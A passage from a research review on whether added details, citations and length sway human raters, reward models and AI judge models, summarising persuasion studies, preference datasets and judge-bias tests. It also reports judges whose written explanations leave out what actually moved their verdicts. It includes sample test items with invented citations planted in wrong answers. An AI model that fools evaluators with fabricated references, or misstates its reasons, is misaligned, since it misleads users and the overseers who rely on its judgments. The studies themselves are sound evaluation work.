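Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues see some evidence here that inaccuracy is a by-product of supplying many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. That also limits what their main result can show about whether people take detail as truth. Participants rated a policy but were not asked whether they believed the individual claims. A person who hears sixteen true statements in favour of a policy may have good reason to think better of it. The count also treats vague and precise checkable statements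 alike, so it measures how much factual material a model supplied, not how specific it was.

### AI against expert persuaders

A later set of experiments directly reduced the amount of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The persuaders discussed ten UK policies by text with people who did not know whether they were talking to a human. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than every group of humans.

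The models' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In one condition, the researchers therefore held the models to the debaters' typical length and speed. Under these limits, the average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models' lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

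This is stronger evidence than a correlation across instructions, because the researchers imposed the limits. But the limits reduced words and speed as well as claims, and any of the three could have mattered. Two other results suggest that claims did. When the researchers analysed words and claims together, claims were more closely associated with persuasion. The limits also lowered ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned by about 12 points out of 100 each, compared with 6 or 7 points for enjoyment and feeling understood.

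The coached debaters are a possible counterexample, though a weak one. After coaching, they made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The increase amounted to just 1.6 extra claims per conversation. At the earlier rate of 0.30 points per claim, these would add about half a point, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

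In a separate experiment, the AI and the canvassers each asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. It is unclear how much the facts contributed, because people rated the AI higher on all seven possible reasons for giving that the researchers asked about, including emotional ones.

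Much of the opinion change also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

The experiments also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, a less reassuring result than the one in the *Science* paper. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims alone explained 75%. The weaker prediction without false claims suggests that they also contributed to persuasion.

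The results may disagree because the projects tested different models. The *Science* paper's largest negative estimate came from an experiment with several small, weak models, whereas Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used only leading models, which are persuasive whether or not their claims are accurate. This difference would not explain the other significant result, in the third study. Neither project found that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, but they disagree about whether false claims are as persuasive.

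Participants showed very little sign of noticing when claims were inaccurate. After each conversation they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings had a correlation of just 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were. The question about lying may have missed people who thought their partner was honestly mistaken. To find out whether participants believed the false claims, researchers would have to ask about each claim separately, and compare true claims with equally specific false ones in otherwise identical conversations.

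## What do preference datasets show about detail and citations?

Developers train models on raters' choices between two answers, and public datasets now contain tens of thousands of these choices. Analysts cannot tell from a single choice, such as the one about South Africa's president, why the rater made it, but with thousands they can estimate how much one feature of an answer matters while holding others constant.

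### What a coefficient means

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as a reward model but gives the hidden score to the model that wrote the answer. Analysts then add a term for each feature they want to study:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

- **β_A and β_B** are the overall strengths of the two models.
- **d** is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as the number of citations, on a normalised scale.
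- **γ** is the coefficient for that feature. If it is positive, raters tend to choose the answer that has more of the feature.

A program finds the values that make the recorded votes most probable. These values include each model's strength because a good model may also cite a lot, and without the strengths, votes it won by answering well would be credited to its citations.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, estimated a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations. If two equally strong models give answers that are one unit apart, the answer with more citations wins with probability

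1 / (1 + e^(−0.209)) ≈ 55%

If its model would otherwise win 70% of the time, the same difference raises that to 74%. One unit is a step on the normalised scale, so the figure does not mean that each extra citation adds five percentage points.

The strengths adjust only for each model's average quality. On a particular question, the answer with more citations may also be based on better material, and the coefficient for citations then includes the effect of that material too.

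### Votes from the public

Search Arena was a website where anyone could ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models that had searched the web, and vote for one. It collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in 2025. Longer answers tended to win. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which corresponds to winning about 58% of otherwise even contests, but it was only 0.156 for simple factual questions.

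Miroyan and colleagues then tested whether it mattered if the cited pages supported the answer's claims. They had a language model split answers into claims, compare each claim with the page it cited, and label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Because this was expensive, they analyzed only about 800 of the 24,069 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Either would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 57%. The coefficient for contradicting citations was not statistically significant.

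Users therefore seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Some irrelevant citations linked to pages that were loosely related to the claim or said something slightly different, so a user would have had to open the page to notice the mismatch.

Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and users may have preferred fuller answers rather than the citations themselves. An answer with thirty cited claims has room for more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones than an answer with ten, so a preference for fuller answers could make both coefficients positive even if nobody looked at a citation. Li and Aral's randomised experiment avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion, although it measured trust rather than choices.

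Users were slightly more likely to prefer answers that cited technical forums, blogs or social media, and less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). After reading some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about current events.

### Votes from researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran similar contests for questions about scientific literature. It began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The dataset contains 20,832 votes. In each contest, both models worked from the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and the organisers removed formatting such as bold type and bullet points from the answers.

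The percentages in this table are the chances of winning an even contest with one more unit of the feature:

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

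The researchers rewarded citations that supported the text about as much as they penalised those that did not. The number of citations hardly mattered.

The researchers' votes were also fairly consistent. On a sample of 400 contests, a second expert in a similar field agreed with the original vote 82% of the time, and voters who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time. OpenAI's o3, the best judge model Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested, agreed with the researchers' votes on a different sample only 65.1% of the time.

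Detail seems to have mattered to these voters too. The organisers read 200 contests between o3, the top-ranked model, and other strong models, and listed o3's fuller explanations of the cited papers among its main strengths. They also read a separate set of contests in which good models did badly, and found that some answers lacked detail and others misrepresented the papers they cited. These findings are the organisers' own readings, so they are weaker evidence than the coefficients.

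### More sources, but fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes and 169 votes from ResearchQA, a dataset with PhD-level annotators. They measured the variety of an answer's sources separately from the number of citations:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and citing each of them twice doesn't change that.

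Hou and colleagues also controlled for length and for how much content each answer had that the other lacked. In SciArena, an answer with one standard deviation more diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, and an answer with more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. In ResearchQA, an answer with more diversity was 11.7 points more likely to win, and one with more citations was 6.5 points less likely.

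This appears to conflict with the small positive coefficient for citations in the original SciArena analysis. But if two answers have equally varied sources, the one with more citations is mostly citing the same sources again. Researchers may like an answer that draws on four papers but dislike one that cites the same four repeatedly. An analysis that only counts citations would combine these two reactions, which could explain a coefficient near zero.

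The ResearchQA annotators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citation numbers did not match the reference list. A reader can spot this error without opening any source.

Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs of answers to four judge models, which could not open the sources. For SciArena, the table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase:

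| Judge | More varied sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen | +6.2 | Not significant |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four judge models favoured varied sources more strongly than people did, but they differed widely on the number of citations. Gemma and Qwen also strongly preferred longer answers, whereas Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to evaluate answers, did not. In ResearchQA, none of them penalised mismatched references as people had. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these models would therefore get different preferences, which would vary with the model chosen.

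When Hou and colleagues changed the years or scrambled the titles in one answer's references, every judge model chose that answer less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping web addresses between references had a much smaller effect, of 2 to 4 points. The judges also penalized wrong past years more than future years, even though a future publication date is obviously an error. The judges were sensitive to how references looked, but it is unclear whether they checked that the references were valid.

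### Why the datasets disagree

Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations, while SciArena's researchers penalised them. One possible reason is that a researcher who knows a field may be able to tell that a paper does not support a claim without looking it up, while a member of the public asking about an unfamiliar subject usually can't.

The voters may also have differed in how much they checked. SciArena's voters were trained, had access to the cited papers and were judging answers meant to report what those papers found. Search Arena's users made requests ranging from recommendations to creative writing, and a weak citation does little harm in many of those.

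On Search Arena, models that retrieved more web pages also cited more, so a long list of citations could indicate a more thorough search. But in SciArena, both models had the same passages, so extra citations did not mean that a model had found more material.

Finally, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues combined irrelevant and contradicting citations, while Miroyan and colleagues kept them separate, and the two teams used different models to label the citations. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so any of them could explain the disagreement. The evaluators' expertise and whether they checked the sources seem the most likely to matter, because a person has to know or read a source to tell whether it supports a claim.

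### Length, specificity and vagueness

The best recent evidence on other kinds of detail, such as names and numbers, comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The researchers used PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said what they wanted from AI and then rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. Most participants saw four answers to the same message, so the researchers could compare answers to the same question rated by the same person.

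They measured what they call informational density by counting numbers and capitalised words, apart from those that begin a sentence, per 100 words. For a one-standard-deviation increase, ratings changed as follows:

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 points |
| Relevance to the question | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Density of names and numbers | −0.51 |
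| Refusals and statements such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

People rewarded length far more than density. Among answers of similar length, those that had more names and numbers did not get higher ratings. People may still have valued specifics, because longer answers usually contain more of them. A 50-word answer with 5 names has the same density as a 100-word answer with 10, so the extra names count towards length in this analysis.

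Participants had rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average. But those who valued this most, relative to other qualities, did not reward density more than other participants did. Participants' ratings of how factual and informative their chosen answer was rose slightly with its length and hardly at all with its density, so people seemed to use length as a cue when judging factuality. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did not check whether the answers were true, so they cannot say whether this cue was valid. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, length did not indicate whether an answer was true.

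The density measure is crude because it counts an irrelevant name as much as a useful one. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words. In written feedback, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. The researchers' method missed many indirect requests.

Specificity does seem to affect preferences when people judge it. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with image descriptions, people tended to prefer the description that others had judged more specific, even after the analysis adjusted for length. The effect was clear in two of three comparisons and borderline in the third. The two studies may differ because specificity about the image is probably closer to what a reader wants than the number of capitalised words is.

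Other datasets suggest that length has a smaller effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that winning answers were only slightly longer than losing ones, and that length alone could not reliably distinguish them.

Evaluators may also prefer vague answers, which can touch on many points and are hard to prove wrong. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers in which a language model had exaggerated one feature, such as vagueness, length or technical jargon. Across five features, exaggeration had a slight negative correlation with human preference (−0.12 on average) but a positive one with a reward model's preference (+0.36). For vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. A preference for long or wide-ranging answers can therefore favour an answer that says a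 little about everything over a more specific one.

### What raters say and what they are told

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 people, who explained each choice in a sentence or two. About 49% of the explanations contained a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and 31% contained one related to length or detail. The second group includes "concise" as well as "detailed", so the 31% does not show how often raters preferred the more detailed answer.

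The instructions to these raters address the distinction between a central claim and its surrounding detail directly. They use the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament:

| Answer | Winner | Date and city |
|---|---|---|
| Spain won on 13 July in Munich | Right | Both wrong |
| England won on 14 July in Berlin | Wrong | Both right |

Raters should prefer the answer that names Spain, even though it contains two errors and the other only one, because the user asked who won. They could search the web to check facts. If two answers were otherwise tied, raters were to slightly favour the shorter one.

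These instructions should make raters less likely to reward accurate detail around a false claim, but only if the raters know the answer or look it up. A rater who did neither would see two equally precise sentences and have no reason to prefer Spain. Wang and colleagues do not report how often raters chose correctly in cases like this.

### Is it reasonable to prefer the detailed answer?

A person can choose a detailed answer without being fooled by it. A reference gives the reader somewhere to look, and a date is more useful than a season if it is right. Suppose a real reference would save someone an hour and an invented one would waste ten minutes. If p is the probability that the reference is real, the expected saving in minutes is

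60p − 10(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above about 14%. This person could sensibly choose an answer with a reference while believing that the reference is probably invented. The vote would look the same as one from a person who was sure it was real.

Collecting accuracy ratings alongside votes can help show how often people prefer the less accurate answer. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, asked clinicians to choose between answers to medical questions and to rate both. In 5,164 comparisons with accuracy ratings, clinicians chose the answer they considered less accurate only 2.1% of the time and the one they considered more accurate 61% of the time. In the remaining 37%, they rated the two as equally accurate.

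Clinicians thus rarely gave up accuracy knowingly for other qualities. When the answers seemed equally accurate, they could reasonably choose on other grounds. Elhassan and colleagues are more critical of the votes. They fitted one statistical model with only accuracy and harmlessness, and another with only length, clarity and completeness. The first scored 0.551 and the second 0.588, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing. They call the features in the second model surface features, but completeness is hardly superficial in a medical answer, because leaving out a warning could harm a patient.

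However, these ratings measure what the clinicians believed. A clinician who accepted an invented dosage because it looked precise would rate the answer as accurate and vote for it. The ratings and vote would be the same if the dosage were right, so such data can show whether people knowingly choose less accurate answers, but not whether detail has misled them.

Some votes may reflect neither how useful raters found an answer nor whether they believed it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a critique of training on human feedback, that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. They recommend showing raters the same pair again later, in a different order or with the question reworded, to see whether the choice changes. SciArena's voters were largely consistent when they judged pairs again. But consistent votes are not necessarily sound, because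 a person who always picks the answer with more references would also be consistent.

To separate usefulness from misplaced belief, researchers would need to know independently which claims were true, and would need to ask raters how likely they thought each claim was. They could then add details at random and compare the results with these predictions:

| What researchers would measure | If detail is only useful | If detail misleads |
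|---|---|---|
| Belief in the central claim after they add details that are no evidence for it | Stays the same | Rises |
| Preference for the detailed answer when raters already know that both central claims are true | Remains | Shrinks |

Both could be true of the same person, in which case the preference would shrink but not disappear. Another test could use pairs like the Euro 2024 example, with some raters voting from the text alone and others able to look up the answer. If raters who couldn't look it up preferred the England answer, usefulness would not explain their preference, because the date and city of a final are of little use to someone who has the wrong winner.

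## Do judge models score an answer higher when specifics are added to it?

Unlike a person, a judge model can compare the same two answers again with no memory of the first comparison. Researchers can ask it for a verdict, insert a reference into one answer, and ask again. If the reference provides no evidence for the central claim, any change in the verdict measures how much the judge relied on the reference as a cue.

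*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of such tests called CALM. In one example, two assistants multiply a pair of vectors and both correctly get 11, but one explains the steps better. Another model then edits the worse answer to cite page 45 of an invented textbook, *Understanding Basic Arithmetic* by J. Smith. The judge should reach the same verdict as before, because the mathematics hasn't changed.

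### Counting changed verdicts

Ye and colleagues measure the robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. Judges also change some verdicts when they see an identical prompt twice, so they measure a consistency rate as well, the share that stay the same when nothing has changed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract one from the other and call the result the excess:

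excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

Suppose a judge model compares 100 pairs of answers. Sending the same prompts again changes 10 verdicts, so the consistency rate is 0.90. Adding a reference to one answer in each pair changes 26 verdicts, so the robustness rate is 0.74. The difference is 0.16, which means that adding references changed 16 more verdicts than repeating the prompts did.

This slightly understates the effect, because chance can also reverse changes the reference caused. If the reference alone would have changed 20 verdicts, chance would reverse 2 of them and change 8 of the other 80, which also gives 26 changes.

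None of these measures shows which way the verdicts moved. Here are two invented judges with the same robustness rate:

| | Judge that likes references | Judge that dislikes them |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the answer before it had a reference | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Switched to it afterwards | 20 | 6 |
| Switched away from it | 6 | 20 |
| Chose it with the reference | 44 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Robustness rate | 0.74 | 0.74 |

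If the reference is always on the worse answer, the second judge will also seem to have become more accurate, although it is only avoiding references. Lukassen and colleagues therefore tested references on the better answer too.

### Judges from 2024

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, an early comparison by Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024), tested whether people and models overlook factual errors and are swayed by fake references or attractive formatting. According to Lukassen and colleagues' summary, the references and formatting swayed both people and models.

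CALM tests six judge models for twelve possible biases. To test for authority bias, Ye and colleagues took 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets and added invented books, web addresses or quotations. The last column below shows the excess, calculated from their published rates. It is approximate because they measured consistency on a larger set of pairs.

| Judge | Same verdict on an identical prompt | Same verdict after adding a citation | Excess |
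|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed about 15% of its verdicts after the edit, but it changed almost as many without it. Web addresses had less effect on the judges than books and quotations did.

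Ye and colleagues interpret the changes as misplaced trust in authority, and describe cases where a judge favoured an answer for its citations. But the rates would be the same if some judges had turned against the cited answers. Lukassen and colleagues also found that most citations in CALM's released file belong to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up. A judge would have had good reason to reject an answer about birds that cited a source on arithmetic. CALM is therefore better evidence that citations influenced these judges than that the judges preferred answers with citations.

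### Newer judges turn against invented references

Lukassen and colleagues wrote new citations for the same 150 pairs and tested two judge models from 2024 and five from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. At the median, a 2026 judge model costs 37 times as much per judgment as a typed decision model. The table shows the share of verdicts that favored the answer the original dataset labels as better.

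| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| Typed decision models (median) | 66% | 81% | 41% |

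Only GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely to choose an answer after it gained a citation. All the other judges were less likely to, and the effect was larger for the 2026 judges than for GPT-4o. When the citation was on the better answer, the effect was 14 verdicts in 100 for GPT-4o and between 26 and 35 for the 2026 judges. The order of the answers hardly affected the 2026 judges' verdicts, which was an improvement, but references still had a large influence.

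Some of the citations were easy to doubt. In one pair, the question asks for the last step in a bird's development, and the answer is that the bird leaves its nest. The edited version attributes this to Nelson Mandela, in a 1994 interview about independence and growth. Invented quotations like this one changed more of the 2026 judges' verdicts than invented web addresses did.

It may be reasonable to mark down an answer for inventing a source. But every citation in the experiment was invented, so a judge that recognised fakes would have given similar verdicts to one that disliked all citations. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could distinguish the two. Hou and colleagues found that judge models penalised scrambled titles, which suggests that models notice some faults in references. Those judges also favoured answers with more varied sources, so a general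 dislike of citations seems unlikely.

The three typed decision models, two of which (Perplexity Decider and Clef) are built on Qwen3.8-27B, also penalized the citation. They preferred the better answer only 30–37% of the time when it had the citation. A judge can therefore penalize a reference without writing an explanation. In most of the tests, the decision models rarely changed a verdict they had given with more than 90% confidence, but adding a citation to the better answer changed even confident verdicts.

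Judges also penalise bad references when they score one answer at a time. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, made eleven edited versions of good answers to 50 questions and had six judges score them from 1 to 10. These are the average scores from GPT-4o:

| Version of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.12 |
| Made longer | 8.78 |
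| With a factual error | 4.00 |
| With an incorrect or irrelevant authoritative reference | 3.94 |

A bad reference lowered an answer's score as much as a factual error did. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave low scores to the answers with factual errors, at 3.38 and 3.22. Adding richer content made little difference to the scores given by JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging.

However, the experiment could hardly have found a large reward for detail, because Gao and colleagues chose the 50 questions whose original answers had scored highest. Those answers averaged 9.12, which left less than one point to gain. The low score for references is also hard to reconcile with how they selected edited answers, since they kept one only if a GPT-4o judge had scored it at about 9 or more.

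### False answers with a citation

In the experiments on references so far, the answer with the reference was usually acceptable apart from the reference itself. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the more worrying case, in which a false answer with a citation is compared with a correct answer without one. It used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common false beliefs. In one pair, the correct answer says that nothing in particular happens to a phone left charging past 100%. The false answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." that supposedly documented that such phones die.

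Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did so 71.2% of the time. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model from Google, was correct 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing at random between two answers.

These judges therefore accepted many false answers with citations, but the experiment cannot show how many they accepted because of the citations, since Yin and colleagues do not give the judges' accuracy on the original pairs. If Claude had also been right 78.8% of the time before the edits, the citations would have had no net effect. The rewriting also made the correct answers more casual or hesitant. One ends with "not totally sure though", which a judge could reasonably mark down even if the other answer had no citation.

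Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain all the errors. When the prompt warned Claude about fake citations, it corrected 62 of its 106 mistakes, so it could recognise many of the correct answers it had rejected. But the warning also told it not to penalise answers for sounding unsure, and that instruction may have helped just as much.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Yin and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those of Lukassen and colleagues. Lukassen and colleagues put the citation in brackets after an otherwise unchanged answer, where it could look out of place, whereas Yin and colleagues had a model work it into the sentence. The studies also used different questions and judges. Yin and colleagues asked for a verdict without an explanation, but this is a less likely cause, because the typed decision models wrote no explanation either and still rated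 answers with citations lower.

### Elaborating the wrong answer

In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for features other than references that mislead judge models. Their program has a strong "teacher" model rewrite the worse answer in a pair, collects the judge's mistakes and explanations, and has the teacher suggest what preferences might have caused them. It then adds each feature the judge is suspected of preferring to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. If the judge makes more errors, the program counts the preference as a bias.

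One of the biases it found is elaboration bias, a preference for more detailed answers even when the details add no value or accuracy. These are results for Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model that judged without extended reasoning:

| Edit to the wrong answer | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 37% |
| Elaboration | 46.8% |
| Length | 43.5% |
| "Numerical bias" | 41.3% |
| Formatting | 40.5% |

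Elaborating the wrong answer therefore led to about 10 more errors per 100 pairs. The teacher model was supposed to keep the answer the same. In a check of 1,838 edited pairs covering three biases, the two answers agreed in 8.5% of pairs, compared with 6.6% before editing, so accidental corrections explain only a small part of the increase in errors.

Another bias on Lai and colleagues' list, "falsifiability bias", closely resembles the error in the Loftus and Palmer example. They define it as a preference for detailed and specific answers, even false or unverifiable ones, over answers that are more accurate but less specific. The evidence for it is weak because it came from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model that got 48.6% of the pairs wrong before any edits, which is close to guessing. The program also counted a bias as confirmed if errors increased at all. One of the biases it confirmed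 in Qwen3-8B raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs.

### Detail, length, formatting and tone

Elaborated answers are usually longer too, so Lai and colleagues tried to separate the effect of elaboration from that of length by cutting edited answers back to about their original length. They did this on a different set of pairs, RewardBench, with wrong answers edited using a mixture of biases, not elaboration alone.

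| Wrong answers | Llama-3.1-8B's errors | Mistral-7B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Edited with several biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same, cut to about the original length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Edited only to be longer | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| The same, cut to about the original length | 24.6% | 29.9% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause, because some of the increase remains after the answers are cut. But only about a tenth of it remains (3.0 of the 21.5 extra points for Llama and 1.4 of 20.0 for Mistral). Cutting may also leave an answer unfinished and removes some of the added detail, so length may not explain the whole drop. For these two small judges, the table is at least as consistent with a strong preference for length as with one for detail.

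Lukassen and colleagues isolated length more cleanly by padding answers with redundant phrases that added no information. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding: its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 95% when the better one was. The 2026 judges penalized it, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. All of the judges had instructions to ignore length but consider "level of detail", so a judge that rewarded relevant specifics would have been following its instructions.

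In Yin and colleagues' experiments, confident tone and formatting had less effect than citations. The confidence test, also built from TruthfulQA, compared an uncertain correct answer with an emphatic false one, and neither cited sources. The formatting test compared a correct plain-text solution to a mathematics problem with a wrong one that had headings, typeset equations and a boxed result.

| Judge | Citations | Confident tone | Formatting |
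|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

These are percentages of correct verdicts. Emphatic false answers paired with hesitant true ones almost never misled Claude, so tone alone is unlikely to explain its errors in the citation test. The false answers in that test also contained academic jargon and could run to four sentences, so the reference may not have been the only cause of the errors. None of these experiments added an accurate but irrelevant detail, such as a real author's name, while keeping length and tone the same.

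### Do stronger judges resist better?

Lai and colleagues built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, by editing the wrong answers in JudgeBench to exploit ten of the biases found in the smallest Qwen model. They kept the pairs in which another model preferred the wrong answer in both orders, then removed by hand those in which the two answers agreed. The edited answers are on average only 8.4% longer than the originals, so length is less likely to explain the model's preference here.

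| Judge | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The three judges that made the fewest errors on the original pairs also made the fewest on the edited ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did better than its predecessor. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 performed almost equally on the original pairs, but GPT-4o did worse on the edited ones. A judge that can work out the right answer needs to rely less on how an answer looks. The size of the increases in errors is harder to interpret, because Lai and colleagues kept pairs that had already fooled a model, which would probably be difficult even without the edits.

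Newer judges therefore seem less influenced by padding and elaboration. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave invented references too much credit, and these references can still mislead newer judges. The 2026 judges often rejected a better answer because of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose about a fifth of the false answers that included one.

### Do judges mention what moved them?

Judge models often explain their verdicts, and developers can sometimes catch undue reliance on references by reading the explanations. In the cases that Ye and colleagues describe, judges named fake citations as a reason for their choice. But when the researchers told a judge that an answer was a revised version, its scores changed while its stated reasons stayed much the same and never mentioned the revision.

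A judge model's mention of a cue does not prove that the cue affected its verdict. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 explained that popularity does not measure accuracy and chose the other answer. Across the test, however, such claims changed 6 in 100 of its verdicts beyond chance.

Asking a judge to review its own verdict has similar limits. One of Yin and colleagues' questions is what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed. The correct answer is that vaccines do not cause autism, and the false one is that Wakefield documented a link in *The Lancet* in 1998. Claude chose the false answer. When asked whether authority had biased this choice, it noted that the paper was fraudulent and had been retracted, but concluded that the choice was unbiased because the false answer addressed the question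 more directly.

That could be true. Wakefield's paper did exist and suggest a link, and the question presupposes that it confirmed one. A single verdict, even with an explanation, cannot show what caused that verdict. Comparing it with the verdict on the same answer without the citation would give better evidence.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) applies such comparisons to judges' explanations. A judge is given two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The summaries are shown with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or an impressive badge that carries no information. The summaries stay the same, so the labels should not affect the judge's verdict or its reasons.

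They then look at cases in which the judge gives the same verdict with swapped labels as with no labels, and measure how far the wording of its explanation shifts towards the false label. This can detect an influence that a count of changed verdicts would miss. They report substantial shifts, which means the judges adapted their explanations to labels that had nothing to do with the text. These experiments changed labels rather than references, but a judge that can do this could also praise an answer's accuracy when it actually favoured the answer because of a reference.

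## Can judge models find a false claim in mostly accurate text?

A judge that compares two answers only has to pick one, but checking a single answer for errors involves deciding whether the text contains an error, locating the false words and correcting them. For the invented Loftus and Palmer reference, a judge could get the first task right just by saying that something is wrong. To locate the error, it would have to point to the title and the reported result, not to the authors or the journal. To correct the error, it would have to know that no such paper exists.

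ReFACT, the collection of scientific answers with planted errors, tests models on all three tasks. Wang and colleagues built it from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. They took the highest-scoring answers to well-rated questions and had a language model make each one false by negating a sentence or replacing a term. Human annotators rejected more than 40% of the altered answers, keeping only those that were coherent and scientifically wrong, with the error correctly marked. The final collection has 1,001 answers, 527 with a negated sentence and 474 with a replaced term. When three annotators checked the same 100 answers, they agreed about 73% of the time, so some items are probably debatable.

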